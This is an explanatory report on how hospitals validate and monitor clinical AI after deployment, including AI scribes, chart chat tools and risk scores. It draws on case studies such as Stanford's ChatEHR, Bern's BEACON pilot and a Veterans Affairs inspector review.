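# Monitoring individual interactions of clinical AI systems after deployment

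## Clinical AI in use and the ways it is measured

Clinical AI is software that uses statistical models, most of them trained on data, to support patient care. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes two broad types. Predictive AI uses patterns in patient data to estimate the likelihood of an outcome, such as a fall or a readmission. Generative AI creates text, images or audio, such as a draft note or a reply to a patient's message.

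Hospitals have used risk scores for decades. For example, software recalculates an inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the latest pulse, temperature and blood results. If the score passes a threshold, an alert opens on the nurse's screen, and the nurse calls a doctor or dismisses the alert. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and 55% used it to read medical images. When a head scan arrives from the emergency department, for instance, the software marks any region that looks like bleeding and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list.

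The most common use, at 73%, is the scribe, also called ambient documentation. It records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a visit note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A chat tool over the patient record works on existing notes. For example, a doctor on a ward round asks whether the patient has ever reacted to penicillin, and the tool replies in a sentence or two.

An agent takes actions as well as producing text. After a visit, it might order a repeat blood test and book the appointment for it. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that Oracle Health, which makes electronic health record software, enabled its agent to create orders autonomously in February 2026. A month later Epic, the market leader in such software, announced a platform that lets any health system staff member set up agents without writing code.

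Each of these episodes is one interaction, meaning one use of an AI system for one purpose, along with its inputs, its output and what people did with the output. The unit is small, so a hypothetical hospital whose AI scribe drafts 20,000 visit notes a month would have that many interactions from the scribe alone.

### The usual metrics

Most of the figures that a vendor shows a hospital come from the older science of diagnostic tests. Suppose the invented hospital also runs a sepsis score on 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom go on to develop sepsis, with these results:

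| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (here 40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (40 of 135, or about 30%), so about 70% of alerts are false. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition (855 of 865, or 99%).

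PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same score, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, it raises 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its PPV falls to about 7%. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, dividing PPV by the prevalence of the condition. The result, called lift, is about 6 in the first set of wards, meaning that a patient with an alert is six times as likely to develop sepsis as the average inpatient.

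AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient with sepsis scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

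Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If 200 patients are each given a 10% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. If 40 do, the score understates the risk by half. AUROC cannot detect this error because it depends only on how patients are ranked, and halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. However, fewer patients would reach the alert threshold.

A model can score well on one metric and badly on another. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a real model for predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUROC met the usual threshold, but when the oversight committee asked how often a high-risk flag was correct, it learned that most of the flags were wrong. A care team that gets ten alerts in a week and sees only one or two of the patients readmitted will soon ignore the alerts.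 Andersen and colleagues reviewed 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI and found that sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and AUROC were the most commonly used metrics, and that the sources gave few arguments for choosing them.

None of these metrics transfers directly to a visit note, which has no single right answer and can go wrong in many ways. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, combines three methods for evaluating generative systems. Closed-question benchmarks resemble medical licensing exams and are cheap to run in large numbers. AI judges grade free text against a written rubric. Clinicians and other experts review a smaller number of outputs by hand. The framework uses all three methods to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness, since an accurate answer can still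 be dangerous or too complex to use.

The simplest measure of a scribe's performance is its error rate. In the invented hospital, 100 of the 20,000 monthly notes contain a serious error, a rate of 0.5%. Software that flags suspect notes to find those 100 can be measured in the same way as the sepsis score, by its sensitivity (the share of the 100 that it flags) and its PPV (the share of its flags that point to a real error).

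### How validation works

Evaluation usually starts with a retrospective test set, which is a collection of past cases with known outcomes. Evaluators run the model on these cases as if the outcomes were still unknown, then compare its predictions with what happened. This method is quick, and most published AUROC figures come from it.

Local validation tests a system again on the hospital's own patients. A small rural hospital using a sepsis score developed at a large teaching hospital may have different patients, laboratory machines and charting habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends local validation, even for systems with regulatory clearance, whenever the patients, equipment, image processing or clinical workflow differ materially from those of the development setting.

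In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients, but clinicians do not see its output. Evaluators store the output and later compare it with what happened. A silent trial can test things that a stored data set cannot, such as whether laboratory results reach the model in time. Andersen and colleagues point out that a model in use can change the outcome it predicts. If an alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as false. A silent trial avoids this problem because clinicians cannot act on the output. However, it does not show how clinicians respond to the tool, which is one reason to follow it with a pilot or a staged rollout. HIT Consultant, a trade outlet, cites research by Tikhomirov, Semmler, Prizant and colleagues, who stress the importance of silent trials and find little use of them in actual deployments.

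All these methods are forms of aggregate validation, which measures a system's average performance over a set of cases, usually before it goes live. Even if a system did well on all of them, a hospital would still not know what the system did in a particular visit, partly because patients and software both change after the test.

### Three questions about one system

Three questions about clinical AI are easy to confuse: whether the model is accurate on average, whether the product works as designed, and what happened in a particular interaction.

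Jennifer Shannon, a physician and child psychiatrist, distinguishes between a data and model layer, an application layer and a runtime layer, where a particular clinician uses the tool with a particular patient. She does so in *Building the infrastructure to close the gap*, a profile published by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). Shannon also co-founded GLACIS, a DiMe partner that sells monitoring of the runtime layer. Her claim that nobody monitors this layer adequately therefore deserves some caution, and the profile offers no count or survey to support it, but the distinction between the layers is valid even if that claim is wrong.

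In the invented hospital, the error rate of 0.5% is a measure of average accuracy, the chance that a note picked at random has a serious error. Engineers can also test what the product does when everything runs, by confirming that the microphone records, that each draft lands in the right chart and that the doctor has to sign before the note becomes final. Suppose a patient's daughter asks about last Tuesday's note, which lists a drug her mother has never taken. Someone has to look at that interaction to answer her, because neither the error rate nor the tests show what happened in it.

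Shannon gives a similar example. A scribe wrote in a note that she had ordered a mood stabiliser for a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder. She had not, and the drug has no clinical indication for that condition. She found the error because she happened to go back to the transcript. A single anecdote cannot show how common such errors are, but *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork, similarly found that good average quality could coexist with consequential errors.

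The question about a single interaction also covers the protections around the model. A safety control is anything meant to prevent or catch a harmful output, such as a filter, a dose check, a rule that escalates to a human, or the clinician's sign-off. Control status means whether a given control was on, ran and returned a result in a given interaction. The invented hospital might have a dose check that compares every drug in a draft note with the patient's medication list. If the drug database was down for twenty minutes on Tuesday, a check during that time was on and started, but returned no result. The draft may still have reached the doctor looking like any other, and the hospital may not know that the check failed for that note.

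Per-interaction monitoring means recording and checking what a deployed system did in individual interactions, either all of them or a chosen sample. It depends on a stored record of each interaction, and many hospitals would have to get at least part of that record from the vendor.

### An immature field

The broadest recent map of AI monitoring comes from NIST, the US standards agency. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026, sort monitoring into six categories:

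- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of outputs
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and controls
- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects on people

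The scheme has no separate category for single interactions, and monitoring them involves several of its categories. An incorrect drug in a note is a functionality problem. A dose check that fails because a database is down is an operational problem, and also a compliance problem if hospital policy requires the check. Whether the doctor read the draft before signing it is a question of human factors. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, so this is not a serious objection to the scheme. But if a hospital gives each category to a different team, there may be no one who can reconstruct a visit.

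The document is based on expert opinion and existing papers. Its authors drafted the categories from 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted quotations from the workshops by theme, and excerpts from the papers were sorted into the same themes. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring are "nascent". One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The document reports no tests of monitoring methods by the team, and it discusses AI in general, with a main focus on generative systems.

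There is little evidence in the medical literature that hospitals are ahead. Andersen and colleagues found only one guideline among their 39 sources, and it offered little on specific metrics. Only nine sources reported a method that anyone had tested or implemented in a clinic, while two thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. Their search ended in November 2023, so newer work is missing. They defined monitoring as tracking the model's performance, so they left out patient-specific quality assurance, such as showing an output to a physician who then decides whether to use it, unless the aim was to evaluate the model.

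### How many hospitals use AI, and how many check it

Using data on 2,203 hospitals from the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, with 69% using predictive AI and 77% using generative AI. The share of hospitals with generative AI connected to the health record system rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 93% of health systems, the organisations that run hospitals, deploy AI, and that fewer than half have a dedicated data environment in which to test it.

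The figures on evaluation are older and cover only hospitals with predictive AI in their record systems. They come from the 2024 round of the same survey, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias. After go-live, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered that they did not know, which is striking because the survey is sent to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology.

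The gap is wider for generative AI. The 2025 questionnaire (AHA, 2025) includes a separate question about what share of its generative tools a hospital has evaluated after implementation. Richwine and colleagues report adoption but not evaluation from that round, so the most recent national evaluation figures do not cover AI scribes, now the most common clinical AI in American hospitals.

Even a full set of answers would reveal little about individual interactions, because the survey's questions are about models. A hospital that recalculates the AUROC of its sepsis score twice a year can truthfully report that it monitors the score. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders, of whom 22% were confident that they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. This is the closest figure for individual interactions, but it is second-hand and measures the leaders'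 confidence without testing whether they could produce the trail.

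## Why validation results do not show what happens in live use

If 0.5% of notes contain serious errors, the hypothetical hospital can expect about 100 such notes among next month's 20,000, but it cannot predict which ones.

The errors may also cluster. Suppose that 400 of the 20,000 visits involve an interpreter, and that 10% of the notes from those visits are seriously wrong:

| | Notes a month | Serious errors | Error rate |
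|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter visits | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All other visits | 19,600 | 60 | 0.3% |
| Total | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% |

Interpreter visits are then 2% of the total and produce 40% of the serious errors. If the hospital had validated the scribe on 1,000 notes chosen at random, it would have found about 5 errors, enough to place the overall rate between 0.2% and 1.2% (95% confidence interval). Only about 20 of those notes would come from interpreter visits, and 2 of them would contain errors. Two errors in 20 notes are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 32%, and there is a 12% chance that 20 such notes would contain no errors.

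### Small groups

The 10% is made up, but there is some evidence that interpreter visits are hard for scribes. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, and played the recordings to two commercial scribes. The first scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the second carried 12. Most were mistakes in interpreting the patient's words (8 out of 10 for the first scribe and 10 out of 10 for the second) rather than the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). In one visit the patient mentioned not hearing well, the interpreter left this out, and one of the notes recorded "no other hearing problems". Twenty scripted mistakes cannot give an error rate for real visits, but they reveal a kind of failure that a test on English-only visits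 would miss. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, reports that most published scribe evaluations have used mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits.

Other small groups have similar problems. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found worse summaries for patients who switched languages during the visit, but no differences by age, background or education. Clinicians surveyed for *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reported that scribes mixed up the speakers when several people attended. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place.

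A hospital that suspects a problem with notes from interpreter visits can test a few hundred of them, but it can't do this for groups nobody has thought of. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, introduced MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI model, and tried it at four sites. At Mount Sinai in New York, they logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. For appointments between 5 and 10 pm, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error of 27 percentage points barely affected the overall figures. Over 40% of the evening appointments were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times of day, which may be why a model calibrated mostly on daytime patients did so badly.

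### Inputs that change or go stale

Unlike a validation set, the data that reach a live system keep changing. The appointment model in New York performed worse during heat waves, storms and floods. The share of missed appointments rose by about 5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.08 from a modest 0.65 on ordinary days.

Equipment also changes after validation. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models for diagnosing breast cancer on images from the original and updated versions of a scanner's software. Two models performed better on images from the updated version and another performed worse, so a hospital could not have assumed that the upgrade would be harmless or affect all its models in the same direction.

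Inputs can also be out of date. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) reports that ChatEHR, Stanford Medicine's tool for asking questions about patient records, originally relied on a database that updated once a night. The developers replaced that database because clinicians need current data. With a nightly database, a doctor who asks about a patient's potassium at 4 pm gets yesterday's value. If evaluators check the tool's answers against the same database, they will mark that answer correct.

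In the extreme case, an algorithm stops receiving inputs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms, which together run over 10,000 times a week. The weekly count for two of them fell to zero. For one, someone had changed the text description attached to a type of MR scan, and the routing software no longer recognised the scans it was supposed to forward. For the other, a change in the technical architecture had cut the algorithm off. The team found both problems by counting runs. An accuracy figure would not have revealed either one, because the algorithms were as accurate as before but were no longer being run on any patients.

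### Changes by the vendor

A hospital may validate one version of a product and use another six months later without knowing it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name customers could use to stay on one fixed version. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, kept its name while the model behind it went through several versions. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety evaluations.

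This affects hospitals because clinical products are often built on such models. One of the two scribes that Rabotin and colleagues tested used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model in a hospital's product may therefore be changed by a company other than the hospital's vendor, and the vendor can also revise the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to write a note. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they tested, so they had to describe the products as they were in June and August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, so a customer might learn more privately.

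An update can also improve average performance while making some cases worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites earlier research that found this pattern in successive versions of language models. Suppose an update at the invented hospital fixes 50 of the 100 monthly errors and introduces 30 new ones. The error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, but 30 patients a month now get a seriously wrong note where the old version would have written a sound one. Any habits doctors had developed for spotting the old errors may not help them spot the new ones.

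### Different outputs from the same input

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Noori and colleagues measured this at UC San Diego Health, where a language model answers questions about patients' charts for a mandatory report on sepsis care. The system asks the model each question several times and takes a majority vote. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers to the same question about the same patient agreed. Agreement was higher for facts written explicitly in the chart, such as whether the patient had refused treatment (98.9%), than for questions that require judgement, such as whether the patient had severe sepsis (88.4%). When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital, the model gave at least one conflicting answer for 36.6% of patients.

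Results were much less consistent in a harder test. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) had AI agents answer questions by talking to a simulated user and searching a database of patient records, and ran each task five times. The share of tasks an agent completed at least once was more than 36 percentage points higher than the share it completed all five times, and in some cases about 60 points higher. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. But even an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task on each attempt will succeed all five times only 33% of the time, though it will almost certainly succeed at least once.

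An AI scribe that wrote a good note from a test recording could write a bad one from the same recording in live use. To find out what a doctor saw, the hospital needs the original output, because running the visit through the scribe again could produce a different note.

### Questions that no test contained

Unlike a scribe, which does one job, a chat tool accepts any question a user types. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of ChatEHR after Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025. By the time the paper was written, 1,075 people had completed the training and become routine users. The paper reports 23,000 sessions in the first three months, but this may be a count of responses, because it defines a session and a conversation as the same thing and elsewhere gives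 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 responses for 9 September to 1 December. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page lists more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026.

Before launch, the developers used MedHELM, a set of 37 benchmarks built around a list of 121 medical tasks, to help choose the models. They then used software to sort users' actual queries into 849 types of task. This count is rough, because the software started from 1,000 groups and merged those that were very similar, and clinicians who checked 100 queries agreed with its labels only about 74% of the time. But even among the twenty most common tasks, only ten were on MedHELM's list.

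The most common task, at 30% of queries, was summarising a patient's history. To estimate the error rate, the developers sampled 10% of conversations, which contained 719 summaries, and used another AI model to compare each summary with passages from the patient's record. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, meaning claims with no basis in the record, such as an undocumented procedure. The other 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the chart had 3.5. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. The counts include any mistakes by the checking model, and many of the claims may have been trivial.

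If the sample was typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,000 summaries in those twelve weeks, with more than 16,000 unsupported claims in total. The sample left out most of those summaries, and user feedback could not cover the rest because only about 5% of users gave any.

Shah and colleagues conclude that benchmarks were insufficient for monitoring the chat tool, and that no set of benchmarks could anticipate everything people would use it for. They are less sceptical of benchmarks for fixed tasks. Stanford also runs seven automations, each of which applies an unchanging prompt to a defined group of patients, for example to find people who might be eligible for hospice care. The team builds a test set with clinician-approved answers for each new automation and reruns it whenever the underlying model changes. This aggregate validation suits an automation because the question stays the same.

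Duke's Scout, a similar tool, also lets users type any instruction about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) analyses these instructions but does not re-evaluate how well Scout carried them out.

### Safety controls outside the test

The invented hospital's 0.5% error rate is for the scribe's drafts. Whether an error ends up in the chart also depends on the dose check and on the doctor who reads and signs the note. If the dose check fails for a day, the drafts' error rate stays at 0.5%, but more of the errors may reach patients.

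Evaluations published by model developers have the same limit. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance rules focus mainly on the model, while many changes after launch affect the parts around it, such as the system prompt or the classifiers that screen for harmful content. A company could loosen a safety classifier without changing the model, and the published evaluation of the model would still be accurate.

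Human oversight is just as hard to test. ChatEHR's training video includes an instruction to verify outputs before relying on them, but Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they get used to the tool. The figure of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary doesn't measure how many of those claims users caught.

*Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, by Halamka and Cerrato, retells a case from a Nevada hospital where an AI alert indicated that a woman was developing sepsis. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to give her intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, so he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. If the woman did have sepsis, a validation study would count the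 alert as a success, even though the standard treatment for sepsis could have harmed her. She avoided that danger because Hart examined her and was willing to disobey.

### Outputs that shape later inputs

An AI system can also change the data that it or another system later uses. Suppose an AI scribe's note includes a drug that the patient has never taken, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. A chat tool may later list the drug among the patient's medications. A checker that compares this answer with the chart, as Stanford's does, will find the drug there and mark the answer as supported.

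A risk score can affect its own later inputs, because clinicians order tests partly in response to its alarms and the results feed into the next score. The best evidence on this comes from an intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern, where Noori and colleagues logged every prediction BEACON made during a trial. BEACON recalculates each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes from bedside measurements and laboratory results. Its validation was careful by the standards of the field. Its developers trained it on data from more than 55,000 of the hospital's own patients and tested it on a held-out final year of data. After the hospital changed its data system in 2024, they tested it again on records from the new system and then ran it silently for a short period.

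The pilot produced 223,840 records from 212 patients over 114 days. The risk score was too low when a patient's latest lactate measurement was old, a failure that nobody at the bedside could have seen. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Analysts took the records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the score should have been high, and grouped them by the age of the latest lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, so a clinician looking at the score would have seen almost no risk in patients who were about to deteriorate.

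The model had probably learned from doctors' habits. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so in the training data a recent test was itself a sign of danger, while an old one suggested that nobody was concerned. The comparison uses different groups of records from only 72 patients, so other differences between patients with fresh and old results may explain some of the gap. But a fall from 0.18 to 0.01 is very large, and all of these patients went on to deteriorate.

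BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it offline. They resampled the data as though everyone had been measured at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. However, they had labelled moments with no lactate or blood pressure measurement as "ambiguous" and excluded them from both training and evaluation. Laboratory results go stale at those moments, so the test left out most of the cases in which the fault would appear. In live use, the system had to give a score at those moments too.

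Clinicians complained that BEACON raised too many alarms just after a patient arrived, and 16.5% of all alarms in the records came in the first hour after admission. These early alarms were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so they did little to distinguish the two groups, and doctors are usually at the bedside during that hour. The hospital introduced a rule that withholds alarms from physicians for the first hour. The rule will also suppress some correct alarms, which seems acceptable if someone is already watching the patient.

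The records also show that 74% of patients had a lactate test in the four hours after a new alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. The hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), meaning that at any given moment in the window, a patient who had not yet been tested was 84% more likely to be tested if there had been an alarm. Doctors may have ordered these tests to confirm what the alarm suggested, but a deteriorating patient could also trigger the alarm and worry the doctor at the same time, and the doctor might have ordered the test anyway. The pilot included only patients whose clinicians received the alarms, so it had no comparison group in which BEACON calculated a risk and nobody saw it.

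If alarms do prompt tests, low scores may also delay them. An alarm leads to a fresh result, which keeps the score informative. After a low score, a doctor may put off testing, and the score drops further as the last result ages. The pilot did not test for this second effect, but the records make both of its steps plausible.

### The case for aggregate validation

A hospital still needs averages, because single cases cannot show a rate. Suppose staff at the invented hospital report three seriously wrong notes in a month. The scribe might have written 3 such notes or 300, because staff may not notice or report every error. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about medical devices, saying that hospitals can't rely on adverse event reports because people file so few. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays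 that the AI has called normal, which would show how often the AI is wrong about them.

A hospital also needs error rates to decide whether to buy a system. If a rival scribe makes serious errors in 2% of notes, it will produce 400 such notes a month, compared with 100 from the current scribe. A test on 1,000 notes would find about 20 with serious errors from the rival and 5 from the current scribe, which is enough to choose between them and a better guide than a frightening story about either one. Only a test can run the same consultations through competing products, as Fox and colleagues did, because in live care a hospital normally records each visit with one scribe.

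In their audit, they found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. That is far above the invented hospital's 0.5%, but they counted many errors that were not serious and gave the scribes no patient record to work from. When they varied the standard that the AI reviewers applied, the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, so an error rate means little unless the vendor also explains what it counted as an error.

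Averages measured before launch can hold up well in live use. The same checking method found 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in ChatEHR's pilot and 2.33 after the wider launch, so the pilot was a good guide to the average, though not to any particular summary. Test sets can also be kept current. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes software that generates new questions and answers from real, de-identified records, so clinicians don't have to update the benchmark by hand. This helps when inputs change, but it does less to address the objection in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026). That paper regards benchmarks as necessary but argues that they rest on assumptions no benchmark can check, such as that a measurable stand-in tracks the real outcome.

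Some projects use one method to find failures and another to measure performance. The developers of *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, reviewed live conversations every week to find recurring failures, such as missed emergencies, and decide what to fix. They did not treat those reviews as an estimate of overall accuracy or safety, and used randomised and blinded analyses for quantitative comparisons.

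In Bern, a single record with a risk of 0.01 and a day-old lactate result seemed to describe a stable patient whom nobody had needed to test. Analysts found the fault only when they pooled thousands of records and sorted them by the age of the result, which they could do only because each record stored the age of its inputs alongside the score. Now that the pattern is known, a clinician or software can go back to one patient's record and flag a low score as suspect if it is based on an old result.

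## Choosing which systems and controls to monitor, and how closely

Few hospitals could log and study every output of every AI tool they run, as the analysts in Bern did for one system, so most have to choose what to monitor. The work has five steps: listing every use of AI, ranking the uses by risk, listing the safety controls for each, writing down what normal behaviour looks like, and naming someone who must act when the system departs from it.

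### Listing every use of AI

Purchasing contracts are a starting point for finding AI systems, but they miss a lot. Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide from a company that sells risk-management software, warns that models built into the patient-record system may not be labelled as AI. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that staff can also make private clinical tools just by refining a prompt, and never tell the organisation. It suggests rewarding people who come forward, for example by building their tool into the record system.

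The list of AI systems should have a separate line for each use, because one product can have several. Stanford's ChatEHR, for example, supports a chat window and seven automations. An error in the automation that looks for surgical infections causes a different kind of harm from an error in the one that reviews bills. Each line should identify the users, the patients, the vendor, the model version if the hospital can get it, and what happens to the output. For an agent, it should also state which actions the agent can take without approval.

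### Ranking by harm and by the chance of catching an error

A use should be a high priority for monitoring if a single wrong output could seriously harm a patient and nobody is likely to notice it in time. Slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), published by the National Academies, describe a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision at the visit was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." This error is dangerous partly because the patient was already taking tacrolimus, so a doctor who skimmed the note might see nothing odd.

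The invented hospital might rank five of its uses like this:

| Use | Possible harm from one wrong output | Who might catch it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | A wrong drug or dose enters the chart | The doctor, who was at the visit but may skim the draft | High |
| Chat tool over the patient record | The answer omits a penicillin allergy | Perhaps nobody, since the doctor asked because they did not know | High |
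| Sepsis score | No alert for a patient with sepsis | Nurses and doctors who examine the patient | High |
| Software that moves urgent head scans up the list | A patient with bleeding waits longer | The radiologist, who reads every scan anyway | Medium |
| Prediction of missed appointments | A patient gets no reminder call | Reception staff, when the patient does not arrive | Low |

The ranks depend on how people work. If radiologists stopped reading the scans that the software classified as normal, the fourth line would move to high even though the software had not changed.

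### The Veterans Affairs review

In its June 2026 *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog, criticised how the VA had ranked three AI tools.

VA lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters clinical details and an instruction, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. The department is also piloting an AI scribe. Federal policy treats a use of AI as high-impact if it serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on health and safety. VA classified the scribe as high-impact but not the chat tools, so only the scribe was subject to the requirements for testing before launch, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, staff training and human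 oversight.

Yet staff were using the chat tools for similar work. Two employees had built an app for sharing prompts, and the inspectors judged 79 of its 135 prompts to be clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising.

VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors had to rely on activity at two internal discussion sites. The busier site had 10,997 active users in 90 days, but people can discuss a tool without using it on a patient's case. VA also could not trace which notes AI had written. The inspectors searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. AI could still have played a part in some of the reported events, because the system had no category for AI and the person filing a report might not have known that AI was involved. The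 review documents no injured patient, but VA had no reliable way to detect injuries caused by the tools.

VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. One said that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and the federal policy does tell agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. This position has some merit, because nobody can test every prompt in advance, and a ban might drive staff to consumer tools that the department cannot see.

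The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as a visit note based on a transcript. They also pointed out that the same federal policy requires safeguards in proportion to risk. They have the better argument here, because if a scribe's draft needs monitoring, so does the draft a clinician gets from Copilot using the same transcript. When the inspectors themselves used Copilot to review interview transcripts and other evidence, they classified the use rather than the product, and did not consider it high-impact because the output was not the main basis for their decisions.

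The department's AI leaders had also launched the chat tools without coordinating with its National Center for Patient Safety. In January, the Inspector General had warned in a preliminary memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. After the memo, the AI leaders added a patient safety representative to the subcommittee that assesses AI.

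The June review made three recommendations to the head of the health service:

1. Define which clinical uses of general chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should be adapted for the chat tools.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to report AI-related events.

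The department agreed with the second and third, and agreed "in principle" with the first. Its target date for all three is April 2027. It plans to issue guidance on performance assessments before deployment, ongoing monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use, and to update its reporting systems to track AI incidents. The plan mentions "transparency mechanisms" but does not explicitly commit to tagging AI-written notes.

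### Controls, normal behaviour and owners

For each use, the hospital then lists the safety controls, the errors each one should catch, and what happens to an output when a control cannot run. The list can expose gaps. If a patient's medication list still included tacrolimus by mistake, the invented hospital's dose check would pass "Continue tacrolimus", and only the doctor's sign-off could keep the error out of the chart. A control that is the only protection against a serious error needs the closest monitoring. The risk ranking also assumes that the controls work, so the scribe is riskier whenever the dose check is down.

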